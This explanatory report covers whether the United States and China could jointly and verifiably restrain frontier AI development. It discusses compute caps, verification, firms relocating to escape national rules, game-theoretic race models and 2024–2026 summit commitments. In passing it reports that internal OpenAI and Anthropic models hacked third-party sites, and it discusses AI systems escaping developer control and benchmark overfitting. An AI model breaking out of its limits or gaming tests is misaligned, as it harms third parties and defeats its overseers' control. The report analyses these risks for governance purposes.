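# Verifiable restraint in AI development between rival states, and AI firms that move to escape national rules

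## What are states being asked to restrain, and why does it matter where AI firms are based?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building their successors. Firms in the United States and China do most of that work. Some researchers, officials and AI companies argue that both governments would gain by limiting it jointly, as long as each could check that the other was complying. In this debate, restraint means any deliberate limit on frontier development, from a slower pace or a cap on training to a full halt.

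Governments worry that advanced AI systems could make weapons of mass destruction easier to build, or could lead to loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. They also worry about falling behind. A government with both worries may refuse to slow down alone but still prefer a joint limit to a race. In September, Associated Press' *China closes AI technology gap with the U.S* (2026) described both countries as racing to build stronger models while voicing concern about the risks.

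AI firms pose a separate difficulty because a national law applies only where its government has some power to enforce it, and firms have some choice over where they incorporate, train, host and sell. Choosing among those places to face lighter rules is called jurisdiction shopping, or regulatory arbitrage. If a country restricts training and its firms respond by training abroad, the rule changes little except where the training happens.

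### What frontier development consists of

Developers produce a frontier model through a training run, in which many thousands of specialised chips adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. They measure the size of a run in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. The total is roughly the number of chips, times the speed of each, times the share of that speed achieved in practice, times the duration. An Nvidia H100, the chip that analysts use as a common unit, performs about 10^15 operations a second in a number format common in training. At 40% of full speed, 100,000 of them would perform about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. Half as many chips could complete the same run in twice the time, so limiting the size of a run is different from limiting the number of chips.

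Developing AI takes data, algorithms, staff and processing power, or compute, which comes from chips housed in data centres. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, written by independent scientists, identifies compute as the most promising input to monitor. Developers cannot do without it, and the amount used in frontier training has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Chips are also physical, so outsiders can see, count and withhold them, whereas anyone can copy data and algorithms.

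Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, is less hopeful. Its *When AI builds itself* says that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos and that their inputs have many ordinary uses. The two positions are compatible. A large data centre is hard to hide because it is bulky and uses a lot of electricity, but seeing the building does not show whether the machines inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Most compute is also outside the largest data centres. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reported that the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 60 very large AI data centres in operation or under construction in July 2026. Together they accounted for only about 27% of the world's deployed AI compute.

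Chips also move between countries, sometimes illegally. Since 2022 the US government has used export controls, laws that require a licence before goods, software or technology leave a country or reach certain users, to keep the most advanced AI chips out of China, but smugglers have repeatedly got round them. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of over 450,000 advanced chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the total smuggled through 2025 between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with a median of 660,000 that would make up about a third of China's compute. That range is wide for a product with so few makers, which is a reason to be cautious about the claim that compute is easy to count.

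The remaining inputs move more easily. A finished model is a file, and a spy who copies it gets the result of the whole training run. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, calls the American lead functionally illusory as long as China can steal model files or algorithmic secrets. An open-weight model doesn't need to be stolen, because anyone can download and run its trained parameters. Staff can also change countries, although for now they are concentrated in a few. Among over 10,000 researchers with papers at the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, found that three-quarters had employers in the United States or China, according to Newsroom America's *TIME Essay Warns AI Race Leaves Most of the World Behind* (2026).

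### The forms restraint can take

A cap on training compute would forbid any training run that uses more than a set number of operations. It is probably the easiest limit to write down. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) use such a cap as an example in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, but warn that proving a developer stayed below it does not show that the cap was set at the right number or that staying below it addressed the danger.

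A cap of this kind would also miss a good deal of automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of building better AI. If that process ever needs no humans, it is called recursive self-improvement. In an early example that Anthropic published in April 2026, a group of Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using roughly $18,000 of compute. Humans had picked the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, but a project this small would fall below any plausible cap on frontier training runs.

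Pacing targets this sort of work. It means controlling the speed of frontier development, without necessarily stopping it. Parrack has in mind a limit on the compute that laboratories use for research and development, while they continue to deploy AI. But the same chips can do either job, so an inspector would need to know what the chips were doing as well as how many there were.

Limits on release restrict only what happens to a model after training. Baker and colleagues describe a rule that would require a developer to test how far a new model widens access to weapons of mass destruction, and to deal with any unmanageable risk before deploying the model at scale. A firm could obey that rule and still use the model in-house, so the rule protects more against misuse by outsiders than against a system that escapes its developer's control. It affects open-weight models most, because nobody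 can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded.

A full halt would stop new frontier development. Its terms would still need to be written, and Anthropic lists three: what triggers a pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates. The company expects it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It thinks a meaningful pause needs several well-resourced laboratories, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions. A laboratory that stopped alone would change who leads and achieve much less.

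### Trust, detectability and verification

Whatever the limit, each government has to judge what the other is doing. Verification is any process that gives one party justified confidence that another is keeping an agreement. Detectability is a lower standard, which requires only that someone could notice a violation. Trust is a willingness to rely on the other side without such evidence, and the United States and China have little of it.

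Suppose a treaty banned training runs above 10^27 FLOP. Satellite images of a new high-voltage line running to an unexplained building might help detect a violation, but verifying compliance would require much more. Baker and colleagues divide verification into two tasks. Inspectors would have to confirm that operators had accurately declared their uses of large-scale compute, and establish that there were no undeclared uses in either known or hidden data centres. Inspecting declared sites cannot prove that there is no secret site elsewhere. The proposed methods range from security features in chips to whistleblowers and espionage, and many of the technical ones do not yet exist in a tested form.

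### Who is at the frontier in late 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the leading American developers. Their closest Chinese rivals include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models) and Z.ai (which makes the GLM models). Z.ai, a Beijing company, listed its shares in Hong Kong in January, according to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body (CAISI, 2026).

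The dispute over how far Chinese firms trail American ones sharpened when Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, wrote that China had caught up, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

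In hacking tests, however, Kimi K3 trailed the strongest models. For *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers gave it 41 tasks that required turning a known software flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the strongest models did so in 20 of the 41 tasks on average. On a simulated company network where a full takeover requires 32 steps, it reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached 28.5. It took over the whole network in one of ten attempts, whereas the earlier GLM-5.2 did not come close on average.

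Most other estimates from 2026 fall between four and nine months. They come from CAISI, its British counterpart UK AISI (the AI Security Institute), Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and the writer Dan Wang in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*.

| Date (2026) | Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier, overall | about 8 months |
| 29 May | Epoch AI | Best open-weight and best closed models, overall | 4 months on average |
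| July | UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and the closed frontier, hacking tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| 16 October | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 and the closed frontier, hacking tasks | 6 to 7 months |
| 12 November | Freedom Frequency | Chinese and American laboratories, overall | 6 to 9 months |

Part of the spread comes from the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 8 to 10 months on tests whose questions are private and only 4 to 6 months on public ones. One likely reason is that developers, on purpose or not, fit their models to questions they can see. Such comparisons also mostly cover released models, so the table would not show a lead in models that firms have held back. OpenAI, for example, cancelled a release in September over safety concerns, as Parrack notes.

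### Where the compute is, and who controls the chips

The gap between the United States and China is far larger in compute than in models. Epoch AI estimates from customs and production data that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to the Taiwanese reporter 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. China's share is about 18% by number of chips, but it relies more on weaker chips, partly because of export controls. Estimates of the overall American advantage range from about seven to one (Freedom Frequency) to about nine to one (Parrack).

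The supply of AI chips is more concentrated than their ownership. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the world's AI compute, and a single Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, which makes China's Ascend AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. China has leverage earlier in the supply chain because it has about 90% of the rare earths needed to make semiconductors, according to Ruberry's *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (2026).

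Because there are so few suppliers, a small group of governments could in principle decide who gets the means to train a frontier model. But the American lead in compute makes a fair bargain harder to find. Freezing each side's compute at its present level would lock in an advantage of at least seven to one, and it is not obvious why Beijing would agree to that.

Most frontier AI developers do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025.

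### Why an agreement between states depends on the firms

A company might have its legal home in one country and its engineers in another, and rent machines in a third from an American owner. The home state could then fine the company, the host state could shut the data centre, and the United States government could order the owner to stop renting. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that developers can rent data-centre capacity in other jurisdictions to avoid checks that rely on where chips are located. A treaty that covered only training on American and Chinese soil would not prevent this. Two governments can promise each other restraint only as far as each can bind its own firms, including their work abroad.

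A state's willingness to bind its AI firms depends on what its rival does. Baker and colleagues write that lawmakers in the United States and China appear to have backed away from more ambitious rules on large-scale AI because each side fears falling behind the other. In Washington, technology lobbyists had argued that strict safety rules would hand America's advantage to China. AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) accepts that the United States might pause or pace its development, but argues that it would then have to seriously pursue reciprocal Chinese restraint. If Chinese laboratories worked under the same verified cap, the lobbyists' argument would lose most of its force, and so would its counterpart in Beijing. A firm that wanted to escape the cap would also have fewer places to go, because it would have to find enough chips in a non-party, a state that has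 not joined the agreement.

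## Why might rival states both gain from restraint?

Two rival states could both gain from restraint if some of the harms from advanced AI would hit both countries whoever caused them, and if racing makes those harms more likely. Each government could then prefer a limit on both countries over a race it might win, even if it neither likes nor trusts the other. Whether it would keep to the limit depends on how bad a disaster it expects and on its chance of getting caught if it cheats.

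### Harms that fall on both sides

Loss of control is the clearest example. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) call it a public cost in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, because a system that escapes its developer also threatens the developer's rival. Like most writers in this debate, they are discussing superintelligence, which is AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every economically relevant field.

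The harm from AI misuse also crosses borders. If a terrorist group used an American or Chinese model to help design a pathogen, the epidemic would not stay in the country that trained the model. Even MacCarthy and Schonander, who oppose anything resembling an arms-control negotiation, argue in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) that the two countries should exchange information on how to stop AI from making it easier to carry out cyberattacks or build biological, chemical and nuclear weapons.

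A race could also start a war, because a government that expected its rival to gain an overwhelming military advantage might attack first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives three reasons to doubt that this would happen: policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not destroy the rival's programme, and both of the leading countries have nuclear weapons. But it also points out that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and that an AI race would add to the existing tension over Taiwan and its chip factories.

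The claim that racing makes such harms more likely rests more on reasoning than on measurement. A developer in a hurry has less time for safety work, and a secretive one can't share what it learns with rivals who face the same problem. Rendall and colleagues add that when developers disagree about what is safe, the least cautious may decide the outcome for everyone. There is recent evidence that AI systems can break out of the limits set for them. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that internal models had hacked third-party sites. Both companies paused training, then largely resumed it after strengthening their safeguards. But these incidents don't show whether the models would have behaved better if their developers had been under less pressure.

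The Center, a liberal think tank in Washington, also argues that the Chinese Communist Party has its own reason for restraint. The Party's core interest is to stay in power, and a rogue AI that caused nationwide chaos could threaten its rule. The Center suspects that Beijing believes it has its own laboratories under control, and worries more about an American one rushing out a model under pressure from competitors and investors. This guess about motives is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. A party with those beliefs would want American restraint, but would accept limits at home only in exchange for it.

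### A two-state example

A simple numerical example shows when a shared interest is enough for both sides to restrain themselves. The numbers are illustrative and are not estimates for the United States or China.

Two equally capable states each choose whether to race or restrain. If only one races, it gains 100 and the other gains nothing. If both make the same choice, each gains 50. If a disaster occurs, neither state gains anything and each loses D. The probability of a disaster is 0.05 if both restrain, 0.3 if one races and 0.4 if both race.

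If both states show restraint, each has a 95% chance of gaining 50 and a 5% chance of losing D, for an average of 47.5 − 0.05D. The other averages are calculated the same way.

| A state's own choice | If the other restrains | If the other races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 47.5 − 0.05D | −0.3D |
| Race | 70 − 0.3D | 30 − 0.4D |

If the other state shows restraint, racing raises the average gain by 22.5 but also raises the risk of disaster by 25 percentage points, so racing is worthwhile only if D is below 90. If the other state races, restraint lowers the average gain by 30 and the risk by 10 percentage points, so restraint is worthwhile only if D is above 300.

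When D is below 90, each state therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both showed restraint. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. When D is between 90 and 300, each state does best by matching the other's choice. This is called a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together and who settle for rabbits if they doubt each other. When D is above 300, each state does better by showing restraint whatever the other does, so they hardly need a treaty.

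A D of 90 is a little less than the prize for winning alone, so a state can leave the prisoner's dilemma without expecting anything like extinction. But at a D of 100, it should restrain only if it is at least 89% sure that the other state will too. That threshold falls to 50% at a D of 150 and 27% at 200.

A similar switch appears in published models. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) built one for RAND, an American research organisation, in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. It describes two countries racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can replace human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. A is the value of getting there first, B is the value of coming second, and x is the chance that a cautious country still wins against a rival that accelerates. If either country accelerates, both suffer a loss c. Acceleration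 is the better reply to either choice as long as (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c. If first place is worth 100 more than second, and the cautious country has a one-in-five chance of winning, the switch comes when c reaches 30. Above that, restraint is the better reply to restraint. It is never the better reply to acceleration, however large c is, because one accelerating country causes the full loss and the other loses nothing more by joining in.

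*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the probability of disaster above which racing alone is no longer worthwhile. That probability is 10% if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also finds that adding risks such as misuse and misalignment to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, similarly argues that incentives favour cooperation once the leading nations understand the dangers of a race. The agreement among these works is weaker evidence than their number suggests, partly because some of them share authors. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also wrote with Rendall, and Dung with Roussel. More importantly, each model's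 cooperative result depends on a large enough shared loss, and none of the models shows how large the real loss would be.

### What a chance of being caught changes

When D is below 90, a promise to restrain is not enough, because each state would do better by breaking it. Detection can remove that incentive. At a D of 60, joint restraint is worth 44.5 to each state, racing alone 52, and joint racing 6. A state that cheats undetected therefore gains 7.5, but it loses 38.5 if the other side catches it early and responds by racing.

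If the chance of early detection is q, cheating is worth 52 − 46q on average. This is less than 44.5 when q is above about 0.163, so a detection chance of a little over 16% is enough to make cheating the worse choice.

The 16% threshold is low because D is fairly high, at 60, and the response is fast. The chance of detection would have to pass 35% at a D of 30, and 56% if there were no shared danger at all. Detection also helps less when it comes late. If a cheat kept half the advantage of its head start, the threshold at a D of 60 would rise to about 33%. False alarms raise the threshold too, because an honest state could find itself in a race anyway. A 10% chance of that would raise it from 16% to about 25%.

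The gains from restraint can also cover the cost of monitoring. At a D of 60, each state is 38.5 better off under joint restraint than in a race, so it would still benefit if it spent anything less than that on monitoring. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) applies a similar test, in which cooperation can hold as long as each country gains at least as much from it as the cost of enough monitoring to discourage secret work. In its model, cooperation can hold until about month 32 if the cost of monitoring is halved, but cannot hold even at the start if the cost is doubled.

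When states compete over many rounds, the threat of a race in later rounds can deter them from cheating now. Abraham and colleagues find that this threat weakens as AGI becomes more likely to arrive in the next round, because a country that has already won has no later rounds to fear. An agreement may therefore be hardest to maintain when AGI is closest.

### Why racers cut safety

The two-state example takes the chances of disaster as given, but in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) they depend on the competitors' choices. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability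 1 − s. Raising s therefore makes a team's AI safer but reduces the team's chance of winning.

Success is worth 1 to the winner, and disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Losing to a team that succeeds is worth 1 − e, where e stands for enmity and ranges from 0, when a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, when it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety level, s, by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning rather than losing is worth s × e. It also adds a risk of ε in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is one case in n with n teams. The two effects balance at s = μ/(en), or at full safety if that value exceeds 1.

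With two teams, full enmity and a μ of 1, safety settles at 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. Halving the enmity between two teams removes the risk. A larger μ also lowers the risk, because differences in capability then matter more and a team gains less by neglecting safety.

More information usually makes the race more dangerous. For two fully hostile teams and a μ of 2, the formulas give no risk if nobody knows any team's capability, a 33% risk if each team knows only its own, and about 42% if everyone knows everything. A team that sees a rival just behind it has a reason to take chances, so inspections that revealed how close the race was could make cheating more tempting. It would be safer for inspections to reveal whether each side was complying and little else. But the model doesn't include an agreement between the teams, and Armstrong and colleagues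 acknowledge that secrecy can get in the way of building trust.

More teams also generally increase the danger, but they can lower it if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. Only weak teams gamble then, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

The model also assumes that a disaster can never be worse than losing to a fully hated rival, a limit that matters for states. Roussel and colleagues remove that limit. They set the value of a safe win at 1, let the harm from losing control exceed it, and assume that a winner who raced has a 15% chance of losing control. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest, with fairly low uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, their formulas give a stag hunt once that harm exceeds about 1.6. Above about 8.9, each state would pause whatever the other did. If the loser still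 received 30% of the value of winning, those thresholds would fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) respond to proposals for a crash American programme, modelled on the Manhattan Project, to reach superintelligence first. For the sake of argument, they accept the assumptions that make a race look necessary and ask what else follows from them. They assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over states with nuclear weapons. They also assume that states are rational, put their own survival first and understand what superintelligence could do.

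Under those assumptions, China would know that an American breakthrough could leave it defenceless, so it would have a strong motive to stop the programme, perhaps through a limited attack on data centres or chip factories. The United States could hardly hide a project of that size. If Chinese spies could get in, China could keep pace by stealing the results, and the United States would gain no lead. If they couldn't, China would have more reason to attack.

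A programme that survived this would still have to control what it built. Katzke and Futerman argue that a decisive advantage requires capabilities to rise very suddenly, since rivals could match gradual progress. A sudden rise would also leave the least time to learn how to control the system. Even a system under firm control would give the few people in charge of it enormous power over their fellow citizens, so an American programme could destroy the democracy it was meant to defend.

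Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both restrain themselves and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. On those numbers, a state should restrain itself if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will. They therefore think verification could work even if it were far from perfect.

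The conclusion depends heavily on the payoff of 2 for racing alone. If that payoff were 9, a state would need to be more than 50% sure that the other side would show restraint before doing so itself, even though the gap between joint restraint and joint racing would be unchanged. Katzke and Futerman emphasise that gap, but the payoff for racing alone matters at least as much, and their argument that it is nearly worthless relies on all three of their dangers being severe.

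They also explain why a state might race despite knowing the risks. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If the United States considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, it will build, because 10% is less than 20%. An agreement that cut the chance of China building superintelligence below 10% would make restraint the safer choice.

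The paper's optimism about inspection has held up worse than the rest of it. Katzke and Futerman argue that arms control works best when inspectors can tell a forbidden activity from ordinary ones without learning much else. They expected a superintelligence project to be distinct from civilian AI and the rest of the economy. But in late 2026, the firms closest to the frontier sell general-purpose models to the public and can develop new ones on the same chips.

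### The case that only the gap matters

An agreement that would benefit both states can still fail if one of them cares mainly about staying ahead of the other. This relative-gains objection has some force. If each state in the two-state example values only the difference between its own gain and its rival's, while still counting a disaster as a loss, joint restraint brings no gain. The value of D at which racing alone stops being worthwhile then rises from 90 to 280.

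If a state also subtracts its rival's share of the disaster from its own, D cancels out and racing is always the better choice. Few governments would be indifferent to their own destruction as long as their rival was destroyed too, but some officials might come close. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials could tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind, much as people who said "Better dead than Red" during the Cold War preferred nuclear war to defeat.

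Fear of defeat has a different effect from a desire for victory. If a state that restrains itself alone loses 100 instead of gaining nothing, because its rival now dominates it, racing alone still stops being worthwhile at a D of 90. But at a D of 150, the confidence that a state needs in the other's restraint rises from 50% to 85%. A frightened state may still want an agreement, but it will insist on better checks.

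### The leader's reluctance

The leading state may see a halt as a concession to its rival. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should build a healthy lead and use part of it for safety when the time came. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a halt in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, but acknowledge that it would give up the American lead.

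They also estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might take about six months to catch up. That is a short time to solve a hard technical problem, so the lead may help safety less than Aschenbrenner hoped. Rendall and colleagues add that his plan relied on China not going to war to stop an American breakthrough, and on Washington using its lead for safety.

In the model that Roussel and colleagues use, the leader is easier to persuade than the laggard. In a winner-takes-all contest where the leader has an 88% chance of winning if both sides make the same choice, it will join a mutual pause however harmful a disaster would be, because the pause keeps it in front. The laggard will join only if the harm from a disaster exceeds about 3.6 times the value of winning. An agreement that let the laggard catch up would remove the leader's advantage, so the leader's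 reluctance is partly about the terms of the pause.

A leading state could settle part of a dispute over AI by sharing its gains with its rival. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a hypothetical crisis in which the United States has about 80% of the world's AI chips and China threatens war over an American breakthrough. The two agree that China will monitor American development, and China might also receive the previous generation of models or a share of the economic growth. American leaders accept because they fear a nuclear war, and they would have less reason to agree without that threat.

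### Disagreement about the danger

The two governments may disagree about D. If one believes it is 200 and the other believes it is 40, the state with the lower estimate will race whatever its rival does, and the rival's best response is to race too.

Expert opinion doesn't settle the matter. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction if AI came to outperform people at every task. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) warns that by the time such disagreements are resolved, it may be too late to set up international controls. Roussel and colleagues think the perceived danger is rising, but most of their evidence comes from experts' open letters, American opinion polls and the safety institutes that several governments have set up since 2023. These sources reveal little about what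 Chinese leaders believe.

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is the best comparison of the two countries' views, though it is now somewhat old. It examined 44 American and Chinese policy and company documents collected in April 2024 and found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. But two governments can name the same risk and still disagree about how much they would sacrifice to avoid it, or mean different things by it. The Center for American Progress notes, for example, that Chinese writers use many definitions of loss of control.

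Rival states could both gain from restraint without fearing the same disaster. A Chinese official who doubts that AI could escape human control may still worry about a war or about terrorists with a capable model. Evidence can also change each side's estimates of the risks. The Center proposes that American officials brief their Chinese counterparts on OpenAI's July incident and take questions.

MacCarthy and Schonander would go no further than exchanges of this kind for now. They want each country to adopt safety measures for its own reasons, without making them conditional on what the other does. That can work for precautions a state would take anyway. It is much less likely to produce a slowdown that requires sacrifice, because in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt a state has no reason to slow down unless the other does too.

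### What restraint would cost, and China's economic view of AI

Restraint also delays any benefits AI would bring. Abraham and colleagues cite estimates of up to $17.1–25.6 trillion a year in worldwide economic value. A commenter on the LessWrong post says that for an individual leader, fast progress could mean the difference between dying of old age and living far longer. In the two-state example, suppose joint restraint brings each state 25 instead of 50. A state then gains by racing alone until D reaches 185. If D is below about 18, both states would rather race than keep the agreement, so they have no shared interest in restraint.

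How much a state gives up depends on the kind of restraint. Scher and colleagues propose letting people keep using today's AI but holding back more capable systems, potentially for decades. If states slowed development instead, they would give up less but would also have less time for safety research.

China might weigh all this differently if it sees AI mainly as an economic technology. Abraham and colleagues note evidence that the United States may focus more on building frontier models and China more on spreading their use. Rendall and colleagues find no clear public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". But Roussel and colleagues report that in 2025 Alibaba's chief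 executive announced a roadmap to superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. This is some evidence to the contrary, although it is a company's plan rather than government policy.

If China does care less about being first, it should be easier to keep from racing. Lowering the prize for racing alone from 100 to 70 lowers the D at which racing is no longer worthwhile from 90 to 6. But a government that thinks of AI as a tool for factories and hospitals may also see little danger in it, and so have little reason to accept inspections or a cap that could slow its economy. China's attitude could also change quickly. Rendall and colleagues warn that it may feel compelled to race if it comes to believe the United States is already racing.

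## Do the United States and China act as if they share this interest?

Since 2024 the leaders of the United States and China have affirmed that humans should control nuclear launches, restarted official talks on AI and agreed to alert each other to serious AI incidents. The American side says they also agreed in November 2026 that AI should not start a major military operation on its own. None of these steps limits frontier development, including how large a model a laboratory in either country can train or how fast it can do so.

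| Meeting | Commitment | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Hold government talks on AI, with no date | Only whether the talks happen |
| Washington, September 2026 | Hold another round of talks in November and set up a channel for AI incidents | Whether the talks happen, but not whether a side keeps quiet about an incident |
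| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans take part in major military decisions (American account only) | No |

### Nuclear launches, and a dialogue that one side announced

When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, both governments' accounts of the meeting said that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This promise required little of either government, since neither had shown any wish to let software launch a missile. It covers only the final decision, so each side can still use AI in the systems that warn of an attack or rank targets, which could shape what the human decides. The promise would also be nearly impossible to verify, because the satellite images used to count missile silos can't show how much thought an officer gives to a computer's advice.

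The two governments held official talks on AI in May 2024. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026), a security scholar at Tsinghua University, calls it remarkable that more than two years then passed without another round.

Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 was supposed to end the gap. Afterwards the Chinese government announced a dialogue on AI, without a time frame. About a week later the American government had issued no similar statement, according to *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid*, an analysis from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Trump's remarks suggested that he and Xi had said little about AI beyond working together on safety standards. By July, American analysts were saying that both governments had agreed to the dialogue, so the two probably differed only in enthusiasm or timing.

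China had a new reason to want talks. In April Anthropic had given a small group of organisations access to Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society writes in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* that Chinese officials first suspected American hype. They then began to worry that American firms might build powerful hacking tools, deny them to China and leave Chinese telephone networks and infrastructure exposed. Lee thinks this gives Beijing a real incentive to support shared practices on misuse, cyberattacks and crisis communication. It is a weaker incentive for restraint, because a government that fears a rival's tools can hurry to build the same tools itself as well as ask for limits on both sides. Lee notes that Beijing sees AI agents as a chance to leap ahead.

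### The Washington summit and the incident channel

On 24 September, China's commerce ministry announced that China and the United States had held their first AI dialogue during the eighth round of their trade talks (Qin 2026, *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*). Xi was in Washington that week, and the two governments published the results of his visit over the next two days.

The American and Chinese texts describing their AI agreement are close to identical. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. In each, the two countries exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for AI incidents. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and Beijing promised it "in November 2026". They also differed over what to call AI. The Trump administration calls it "super intelligence", and the White House reported that both sides had agreed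 to use that name. China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American term, according to 羊城派's *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026). The disagreement is trivial, but it appeared in descriptions of the same agreement a day after the two governments made it.

The channel is the most practical result of the summits. Suppose an American company lost control of an AI agent and the agent began breaking into Chinese servers. Xiao warns that because the two countries trust each other so little, a technical failure of this kind could look like a deliberate attack, and a government might have little time to tell the difference. A prompt message from Washington could help, and so could a separate agreement between the two armed forces. Xinhua's *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026), the official Chinese list of outcomes, states that they will sign, as soon as possible, a memorandum on preventing and handling crises.

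Nobody has explained when either side would have to use the channel. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would count and what each side would tell the other. Almost two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in public statements about who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

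A government also can't pass on a warning it hasn't received, so the channel depends on firms quickly telling their own governments about failures that may embarrass them. Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap", in which companies and researchers know most about frontier risks while governments hold the power to act on them. Even if a firm reports an incident, its government could keep the incident secret, and the rival might never find out. The channel could be valuable for preventing misunderstandings, but it does very little to verify anything.

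### Shenzhen, and the session due in November

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had worked on the channel with Chinese officials before the September summit. In a speech on 10 November, he said he expected the two sides to use the next round to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

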